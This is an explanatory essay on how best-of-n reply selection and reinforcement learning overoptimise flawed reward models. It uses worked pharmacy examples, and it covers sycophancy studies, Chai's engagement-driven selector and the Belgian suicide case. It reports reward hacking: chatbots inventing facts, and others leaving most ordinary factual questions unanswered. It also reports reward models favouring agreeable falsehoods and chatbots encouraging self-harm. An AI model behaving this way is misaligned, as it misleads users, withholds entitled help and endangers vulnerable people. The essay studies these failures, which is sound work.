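When a reward model overrates a bad reply, the selector shows that reply whenever it appears among the drafts, and reinforcement learning makes the generator write it more often. A reward model can also accurately measure the wrong thing, such as how long people keep chatting. To measure the damage from overrating, researchers need to know the true quality of the chosen replies as well as their scores, and having people judge enough replies would be very expensive.

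### A "gold" model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's replies against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

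The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers fitted a curve for each method, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gold score, set to zero for the starting model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors undo the gain. (This $\beta$ is not the weight on the divergence penalty used in training.) Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

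Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for a best-of-n system. The slope of the curve is $1 - 0.5d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = 2$. That is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 drafts:

| Drafts | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. In this example, 16 drafts achieve 90% of the best possible gold score, and a developer who draws 1,000 loses only 5%. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and its prediction held when they tested it with 60,000.

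The curve for reinforcement learning bends much more slowly, because $\ln d$ grows more slowly than $d$. With the same two coefficients, it would peak at $d = e^3 \approx 20$, or about 400 nats. The real coefficients differ between the methods, so this is not a forecast, but in the experiments reinforcement learning did need far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the replies and to make them worse. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, so its divergence builds up quickly. Some of that divergence comes from changes that affect neither score.

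Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

Larger proxies and more labels both improved gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Penalizing divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

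People sometimes prefer a reply that only looks right, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score such replies highly. The experiment leaves out this source of error because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so real systems could go wrong sooner than these curves suggest.

### How extra drafts make replies worse

Some errors in a reward model only waste effort. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The share of the score's rise that is real equals

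$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the gain in score is real. But the replies still get better as the scores rise, so such noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

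A single rare mistake is enough to produce the rise and fall. Suppose the pharmacy's generator writes three kinds of draft for the customer who missed a tablet:

| Draft | Share of drafts | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advice not to double the dose | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague but harmless | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detailed, confident instructions to take both tablets | 0.1% | 0 | 1.5 |

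The reward model is right about 999 drafts in 1,000. The system shows clear advice if at least one draft contains it and none contains the dangerous instructions. Adding the cases in which every draft is vague gives an average true quality of $0.999^n - 0.5 \times 0.899^n$:

| Drafts | Chance of showing the dangerous reply | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
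| 4 | 0.4% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 38 | 3.7% | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.32 | 0.37 |

The first few drafts help because they often add clear advice to a pool that had none. By 38 drafts, almost every pool contains clear advice, and each further draft mainly increases the chance that the pool also contains the dangerous reply.

An ordinary test of this reward model would probably miss the problem, since the model ranks only about 0.2% of pairs incorrectly. Tuning $n$ for average quality would not make the system safe either. Average quality peaks at 38 drafts, where one customer in 27 gets the dangerous reply, up from one in 1,000 with a single draft.

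### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

In their theoretical analysis of this trade-off, Huang and colleagues describe the base model by its coverage, which measures how readily it writes the replies that an ideal system would give. If $P^*$ is the ideal system's distribution and $Q$ is the base model's, the coverage coefficient is

$$C = \sum_y P^*(y)\, \frac{P^*(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If the ideal system always gives one particular reply, and the base model writes it in one draft out of ten, $C$ is 10. A high value means *poor* coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n's average true reward falls short of the ideal by at most

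$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's drafts. The first term covers the risk that the pool has no good reply, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The second covers the risk that the selector picks an overrated one, and it grows without limit.

With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound for 16 drafts is 0.67, mostly because good replies may be missing from the drafts. The bound falls to its minimum of 0.19 at about 159 drafts, then rises to about 1 at 10,000 drafts, where it guarantees nothing. The best guarantee any method could offer here is about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon = 0.03$.

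Best-of-n can fall short of the best possible guarantee because raising $n$, the only way to find rarer good replies, also increases the effect of the selector's rare mistakes. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of $n$ achieves that guarantee. However, a well-chosen $n$ comes close to it if the ideal system never makes any single reply very much more likely than the base model does. This condition holds for many tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

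Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs separate settings. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ replies from the base model and score them.
2. Give each reply a weight of $(r - \lambda)/\beta$, where $r$ is its score, or zero if that number is negative. Choose the cutoff $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of drafts in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and show the first one accepted.

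Suppose four drafts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The cutoff is about 0.37, and the weights are 2.67, 1.17, 0.17 and 0. The system therefore shows the four replies about 67%, 29%, 4% and 0% of the time, whereas best-of-4 would always show the first.

A reply's weight is also roughly the factor by which the method raises its probability. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the weight can't exceed 6, however many drafts the system draws. Extra drafts then make the sampling more accurate without giving an overrated reply more influence. "Pessimism" means this caution about replies the base model rarely writes, because their high scores are the least reliable.

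Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The base model was Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in its accuracy with best-of-8,192, followed by the change with the pessimistic method:

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
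|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-8,192 did worse than a single draft and the pessimistic method did not. Many other differences are within the margin of error. Best-of-n was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the best $\beta$ for their own method but did not tune $n$. The reward model mattered much more than the algorithm. On MATH, replacing OASST with Llama-RM raised the gain from about 3% to about 42% with either method.

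### The same question judged by win rate

Adam Block, one of the authors of that analysis, later reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen $n$ it is optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor. The two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions:

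| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average true reward | High win rate against a single draft from the base model |
| Reward model's error | Average squared error in its scores | Share of pairs it ranks wrongly |
| Mismatch between ideal and base model | Coverage coefficient $C$ | Amount by which the ideal probabilities exceed $M$ times the base model's |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ | Can fall well short of the best guarantee | Nearly matches the best guarantee |

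The change of aim from average reward to win rate matters most, because Huang and colleagues' difficult cases depend on a few rare replies with very high true rewards. Missing those replies greatly lowers the average reward but hardly affects the win rate. A reply better than 99.9% of the base model's drafts already wins 99.9% of comparisons with them, so even a far better reply could add only a tenth of a percentage point.

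Sriraman and Block defend their choice by pointing out that developers usually train reward models on comparisons and often judge chatbots the same way. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the reply that best-of-n shows. They also argue that where people have only compared replies, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists.

This defence is convincing for style and general helpfulness but much less so for safety. A win rate counts a clumsy reply and a reply that recommends a fatal dose as one loss each. The pharmacy cares how bad the worst replies are, so a guarantee about the win rate has limited use there.

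Best-of-n can still draw too many drafts under the new assumptions. The bound on its shortfall contains the term $n \times \text{pairwise error}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For the pharmacy's reward model, which misranks 0.2% of pairs, this product is 0.08 at 38 drafts and 2 at 1,000, where the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ replies, keeping the top $N/M$ and showing one of these at random. This is in effect Taylor's quantilizer, which they reach by a different argument. In the pharmacy example with $M = 38$, a system that draws 1,000 drafts would pick at random from the top 27. On average, one of those 27 gives the dangerous instructions and almost all the rest are clear advice, so the average true quality is about 0.96, compared with 0.37 for best-of-1,000. The dangerous reply still reaches about one customer in 27, and only a smaller $M$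 or a better reward model would make it rarer. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, and expect best-of-n to remain the more common choice where developers can tune $n$.

### Tuning the number of drafts

The easiest remedy is to stop increasing the selection pressure before the replies get worse. To find that point, a developer needs true quality judgements for a sample of scored replies. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses such a sample to estimate the value of $n$, or of the temperature in soft best-of-n, that gives the highest true reward.

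A developer who increases the number of drafts, $n$, until average quality first declines could sometimes stop too soon, because quality can fall and then rise again. Suppose replies have a quality of 1 if their scores fall between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Average quality then rises from 0.11 with one draft to 0.13 with two, falls to 0.08 with seven and climbs to 0.70 with about 255. This contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues, that true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, whatever the relation between score and quality. Average quality has a single peak if the quality of individual replies first rises and then falls as the score increases, which is probably the more common pattern.

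The best $n$ also varies between messages, and Huang and colleagues warn that finding it for each message may be impossible. The pharmacy's reward model might be reliable on opening hours but poor on drug interactions. A single value of $n$ would then be too low for the first topic and too high for the second.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of replies and shows the one with the highest score. The developer sets the average number, $\mu + 1$, which doesn't have to be a whole number. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output distribution differs by less than 0.007 nats from that of the best policy under a penalty for diverging from the original model. No reply becomes more than $\mu + 1$ times as likely as it was under that model.

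### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n, which usually but not always shows the highest-scoring draft, can reduce the harm from an overrated reply, but how well it works depends on how far the reward model overrates that reply. In the pharmacy example, the dangerous reply scores 1.5 and clear advice scores 1. With a very large pool, no temperature raises average quality above 0.74, because any temperature that favours clear advice over vague advice favours the dangerous reply even more. Best-of-38 reaches 0.95. If the dangerous reply scored 1.05, a well-chosen temperature would reach 0.98, while best-of-38 would stay at 0.95 because the order of the scores would be the same.

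Soft selection suits a reward model that makes small mistakes in its highest scores. It gives little protection against large mistakes unless the developer also limits the number of drafts.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) calculates how much this can help in a simple case where several models judge which of two answers is correct. With typical values for the models' reliability, one model is right 84% of the time, and five models with independent errors are right 98.7% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reach only 90%, and no number of them can exceed 92%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, so adding more may help little.

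Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's method learns how much weight to give each scoring model from a small set of prompts with known true scores. It can give a model negative weight if its scores fall as true quality rises. They report that this made selection more robust in mathematics and in questions about images, without reducing performance.

A simpler ensemble did worse than a single reward model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on the lower of two reward models' scores. The reward models came from different model families, which should have made their errors less alike. Judge models preferred the trained chatbot's replies to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% after ordinary training on one reward model. The replies also grew to an average of 728 tokens. A length penalty, another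 common precaution, kept replies short but lowered the win rate to 60.4%. The researchers did not test either precaution with best-of-n, where the generator can't learn to exploit weaknesses the two reward models share.

### Choosing by comparison instead of score

A single score for each draft can't represent every pattern of preferences. A group of people might prefer draft A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) compares every pair of drafts using a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Its Best-of-Nash method then chooses how often to show each draft so that no draft would be preferred to the one shown more than half the time. If the three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, the method shows each draft a third of the time.

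Hosseini and colleagues report that their methods matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on TLDR, a summarisation dataset. Their theoretical guarantee is much less useful. It multiplies the preference model's error by a coverage number that is at least 1 divided by the probability of the base model's rarest reply. If that probability is one in 10,000 and the error is 0.01, the bound is 300, although the quantity it limits can never exceed 1. Real language models can write far rarer replies. The preference model can also be wrong, so the method removes only one cause of bad selection.

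### Training the reward model on more comparisons

Improving the reward model has had the largest measured effect. Wang, Du and colleagues calculated a "capture index", the share of the rise in the reward model's score that the gold score did not match. An index of 0 means all the improvement was real, and 1 means none of it was. For best-of-64, the index fell from 0.42 with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000.

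Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the returns from more comparison data diminish quickly. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 drafts. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 3,000 comparisons raises the peak by as much as going from 3,000 to about 18,000, or from 18,000 to about 129,000.

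Their theory explains why. As with a pool of drafts, the gain from picking the best of $m$ replies grows only like $\sqrt{\ln m}$ if quality follows a bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, so they can't be used to find a reply better than the best of those $2M$. The same argument sets a useful limit on $n$, which should grow with the number of comparisons the developer collects, at a rate between $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$.

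The experiments support diminishing returns more firmly than they support the exact formula. With the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, $\ln M$ fitted that model's results slightly better.

### Selection and reinforcement learning in 2026

In a September 2026 study, Aouad and colleagues found the same growth with data for best-of-n and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning. For the idealised version, they gave more weight to high-scoring replies among the 8,192 they had already drawn, without training a new model. The result suggests the two methods share a limit set by the reward model's data. It can't show what happens when training leads a model to write replies the base model almost never would.

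The October study by Wang, Du and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, as both generators and reward models. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models. With best-of-n, the gold score did not fall at up to 256 drafts. Under reinforcement learning, it levelled off while the reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from its peak. The researchers credit the penalty on divergence with preventing a steeper fall, and the fall was larger in a run with a smaller penalty.

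They also compared the capture index at the same divergence of 4 nats, which for best-of-n means about 147 drafts:

| Generator and reward model | Best-of-n, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama, Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama, Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

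At 4 nats, reinforcement learning had a smaller share of its reward-model gain unmatched by the gold score than best-of-n did in three of the four pairings. (The negative figure means that the gold score rose more than the reward model's score.) But training continued to between 112 and 261 nats, and by then the gold score did not match 41% to 66% of the gain. Best-of-n cannot practically go that far, because reaching even 20 nats would take more than a billion drafts.

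Overoptimisation looks milder in these results than in the 2022 curves, at least for average quality and for numbers of drafts that are practical for a chatbot. The results don't show that selection is safe, because average quality can keep improving while unsafe replies become more common. Wachi and colleagues found that unsafe replies increased with pool size when they used one particular reward model. Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Wang, Du and colleagues relied on models to define true quality, so human judges might place the peaks elsewhere.

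Wang, Du and colleagues found one remedy that worked in reinforcement learning. During training, they replaced the reward model's score with the gold score for a random sample of replies, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the reply by too much. Checking 20% of replies with small penalties raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%, although the expected penalty was the same. They think this is partly because a few huge penalties dominated each training step.

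Tests of the trained models also show how a faulty reward model can affect a chatbot's behaviour. Neither the Qwen nor the Llama reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident detail, and chatbots trained with it invented facts about non-existent laws, books and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama reward model gave high scores to replies that explained how to look something up. Chatbots trained with it invented facts much less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training.

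The researchers did not run these tests on best-of-n, but its worst case can be estimated. Before training, the Llama generator left 21% of the factual questions unanswered. If each draft had that chance of giving no answer, a selector that always chose such drafts from a pool of 16 would leave about 98% of questions unanswered, the same as with reinforcement learning. Limiting the number of drafts therefore protects users from faults that are rare in the base model's drafts, but not from common ones.

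## Selecting replies for engagement or agreement

A selector can do what its developer wants and still be bad for the person reading the replies. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company trained a selector to pick replies that would keep people chatting and bring them back. They argue that a chatbot for casual conversation exists to entertain, and that people who enjoy it will talk for longer and return.

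### How users' behaviour became labels

Chai's reward model learned mainly from what users did, so the company didn't have to pay people to compare replies. One kind of label was 1 if the user sent at least a set number of further messages after the reply, usually one or two, and 0 otherwise. Another was 0 if the user pressed the regenerate button. The researchers also tried star ratings, which worked less well.

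In this invented chat, a reply needs two further messages to count as having kept the conversation going:

| Reply | What the user did next | Kept the user chatting | Not regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How was work?" | Answered and chatted on | 1 | 1 |
| "Work is work." | Asked for a different reply, then chatted on | 1 | 0 |
| "You sound exhausted. Get some sleep." | Wrote "You're right, good night" and left | 0 | 1 |

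The third reply gets a 0 in the first column because the user took its advice. The pharmacy's advice not to double the dose would probably get a 0 too. A reward model trained on millions of such labels should learn to give low scores to replies that reliably end a conversation, including good advice to go and do something else. This follows from the labelling rule, but Irvine and colleagues did not test for it. In an undated blog post, Chai Research lists ending the conversation first among the signs of a bad reply. The app was then serving more than 70 million replies a day, which gave the company about 6 million ended conversations and 14 million regenerated replies to learn from.

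The generator was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue made it dull. GPT-J wrote four drafts for each message, and a reward model as small as one-fiftieth its size picked one. Choosing from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but cost four times as much to run. Each second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%, so the researchers stayed with four.

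### Checking the reported gains

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the selector and tracked them for at least 12 hours. The more promising selectors went on to a 30-day test with new users, at least 10,000 in each group. One such test compared three goals for the selector:

| The selector favoured replies that users would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
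|---|---|---|
| Follow with more messages | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper's headline claim that retention rose by more than 30% is therefore based on a test, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. The gain is relative, so if 10% of new users would have come back without the selector, about 13% came back with it. The paper doesn't give the actual starting figure.

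The other headline claim, that conversations became up to 70% longer, appears only in the abstract. In the detailed results, the largest gain from a selector alone is about 51%. Compounding that with the 14% gain from using 16 drafts gives roughly 71%, which may be the source of the number, but the researchers report no test that combined the two. They also write in the abstract that the longer conversations led to the higher retention, although the selector with the 30% retention gain made conversations only 17% longer. The paper is unfinished in places, with an X where several numbers should be.

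The selector that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least of the three. The one that avoided replies users rejected improved it about twice as much. This is the best evidence for Chai's view that people came back because they liked the replies, and it suggests that keeping people talking and giving them what they want are different goals, even commercially.

### What Chai did not measure

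None of these tests measured whether the extra time left users better or worse off. Retention rises by the same amount whether a person comes back for fun or because they can't stay away.

The length figures also exclude conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations on the app had more than 500 messages and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Those conversations would be the first place to look for signs that the selector encouraged compulsive use.

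Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), drawing on the Belgian newspaper La Libre, reported that a man died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a Chai chatbot named Eliza. His widow, who supplied the chat logs, said that the chatbot had encouraged him and that he would otherwise still be alive. A report in the AI Incident Database adds that he had a history of psychological difficulties. It also describes a test in which De Standaard journalists posed as a depressed person, and a chatbot they had created on the app encouraged them to die.

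Neither report shows that the selector was running in those conversations or that it caused the harm. Co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work, but he could have meant either the fine-tuning or the selection. Even if a selector was involved, it chose from only four drafts, so the generator must already have been writing such replies fairly often. Irvine and colleagues describe no safety filter that would have removed them.

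After the death, Chai added a help message beneath replies in conversations about dangerous subjects. Vice tried the app again and still got harmful material about suicide when it asked. In describing the fix, co-founder William Beauchamp mentioned no change to how the app chose its replies.

### Selecting replies that agree with the user

A selector meant to reward helpfulness can also favour sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They first analysed 15,000 human comparisons of the kind used to train that reward model. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views. They also tended to prefer truthful replies, and no single feature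 changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then used the reward model to select replies. For each prompt, they drew 32 drafts from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to choose from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 32. They compared this with using the same reward model with a short exchange placed before each conversation, in which the user asks for an honest answer that ignores any of the user's opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees.

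Three tests measured sycophancy:

- whether feedback on an argument became warmer when the user said they liked it
- whether answers to factual questions moved towards the user's guess
- whether the reply repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

The ordinary selector consistently chose more sycophantic replies than the instructed one, but on the second and third tests its choices were still less sycophantic than a single draft. Without the instructed selector for comparison, the ordinary one would have looked successful, because nobody would have seen how much more honest the available drafts were.

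During reinforcement learning against the same reward model, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes about poems more often as training progressed, whereas selection had reduced this behavior. The two results aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because they started from different models and the training covered many other kinds of prompt.

A harder experiment used 266 common misconceptions. This time the researchers told the generator to agree with the user and drew 4,096 drafts for each misconception. They compared the ordinary reward model with a perfect selector that always preferred a truthful draft. On the hardest misconceptions, the perfect selector still chose a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the drafts were truthful, while the reward model did so about 75% of the time. So in roughly half of these cases, a truthful draft was available but the reward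 model scored an agreeable falsehood higher.

Presentation explains part of this. The reward model scored a polished sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more of their judgements would therefore not be enough to train a reward model to score true replies higher.

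### Evidence from newer models

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a similar test on a recent reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that could distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values, and drew 32 drafts for each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting with a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not substantially change the rate of these replies. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

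This is better than we would expect from the users' own ratings. In more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. A selector trained on these ratings would learn to avoid the harms that users notice and might learn to favour the ones they don't. The ratings covered whole conversations, so we can't tell from them which replies people liked.

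In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 published versions of models from five families. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained as assistants and present in every version afterward. When the user named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Some of the trained versions had learned from example replies but not yet from preferences, so reward models are unlikely to be the only cause. The limited direct evidence about current reward models suggests that they correct agreement less than they could.

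### Changing what the selector is for

The instructed selector in the 2023 experiment needed two extra messages in its input and no training at all. Chai's selector was nearly as easy to move. Irvine and colleagues attached it to Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned, and measured conversation length against Chai's generator without a selector:

| Generator | Without the selector | With the selector |
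|---|---|---|
| Chai's GPT-J | – | +37% |
| Pygmalion | +16% | +54% |

The selector improved a generator it had not been trained on about as much as it improved its own. Chai could also compare several selectors on live users in half a day. A developer who already has two reward models can therefore change what a chatbot's replies are selected for within a day, and change it back if the results are poor.

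That speed helps a developer who wants to fix something. Chai could have stopped treating the end of a conversation as a failure, or penalized replies that encourage self-harm, without retraining GPT-J. It helps a company that wants to raise retention before the end of a quarter just as much. Users would get no notice of the change, because the generator behind their favourite character would be the same.

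A similar worry came up in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, which had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) says that 40 attorneys general were concerned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions. These restrictions governed access rather than reply selection, but a new owner could change a selector's goal just as easily unless a law or contract fixes it.

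Companies can also pursue engagement through training. In an undated promotional release, CHAI lists best-of-n alongside several direct optimisation methods and credits them all with more engaging conversations and longer retention. The company would have had the same goal for its chatbots without selection.

### What an outsider would need to see

A separate selector should be easier to examine than a tendency spread through a generator's weights, because an examiner can give the selector two replies to the same message and see which scores higher. In a test of a companion app, one reply might encourage a lonely user to call a friend and the other might ask them to stay in the app. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model similarly, but they worked at Anthropic and could read its scores.

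Someone who can only chat with the app learns much less. Suppose one in five of the generator's drafts tells a tired user to log off, and the selector always picks a draft that doesn't if there is one. With four independent drafts, the user sees that advice only when all four contain it, with probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or one time in 625. A tester would notice that the chatbot hardly ever tells users to log off, but couldn't tell whether the generator rarely writes that advice or the selector usually rejects it.

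To find out, an examiner would need the selector's scores, a sample of the drafts it rejected, and dated records of which selector was in use. The definition of the training labels may be even more revealing, because the scores come from a neural network without an explanation, while anyone can understand and object to a goal like "the user sent two more messages". Irvine and colleagues published models, code and anonymised conversations, which outsiders can use to study the selectors of 2023 but not to determine what the app runs today.

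Outsiders with comparable access can also study trained tendencies. Because developers had published versions of their models from before and after each training step, Yao and colleagues could locate the step at which models begin to give way. A selector is easier to study because an examiner can switch it off and compare the replies without an older copy of the generator.

Regulators can demand some of this information. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legal notices to Chai and three other companion services in October 2025, asking about their safety systems. Such notices are backed by civil penalties, according to eSafety. The regulator found that most of the four services did not refer users who discussed suicide or self-harm to suitable support, though it did not single out Chai. Chai replied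 that it had made or planned improvements, including redirecting prompts linked to certain harms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research (Chai) compliance* (2026).

Written answers like these depend on the company's own account of its system. With a log of rejected drafts, an investigator could check that account. If Chai's selector was running during the Belgian man's conversations, the investigator could also see whether the generator had produced a safer reply that he never saw.

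## Selection that may refuse to answer, and what it can certify

Chai's selector always sent one of its four drafts, even if all four were harmful. LaMDA's safety threshold could reject every draft. A system that can reject every draft sometimes has to send a fixed fallback instead of an answer. Users lose some good replies, but developers can make some guarantees about the replies that are sent. Each guarantee depends on conditions that a public chatbot may not meet.

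### What a filter lets through

A filter can miss a bad draft, and it can raise a false alarm over a good one. Suppose a share $b$ of drafts are bad, the filter misses a share $m$ of those, and it blocks a share $f$ of the good ones. The share of bad replies among those that users see is then

$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Say the pharmacy's filter misses 10% of bad drafts and blocks 4% of good ones. Most customers ask ordinary questions, to which the generator writes a bad draft 1% of the time. A few send messages that push it towards bad advice, and 90% of its drafts for them are bad:

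| | Ordinary message | Difficult message |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts before filtering | 1% | 90% |
| Bad replies among those shown | 0.1% | 48% |
| Messages that get no reply | 4.9% | 81% |
| Good drafts among those withheld | 81% | 0.5% |

The filter's two error rates are the same in both columns. For ordinary messages, about four in five of the drafts it withholds are fine. For difficult messages, nearly half of the drafts it shows are bad. Tests on typical conversations would reveal the first problem but not the second.

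### Trying again until something passes

An obvious way to avoid sending so many fallbacks is to generate another draft whenever the filter blocks one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the result. If $s$ is the share of drafts that pass and $a$ is the share that pass and are good, the chance of sending a good reply within $N$ tries is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

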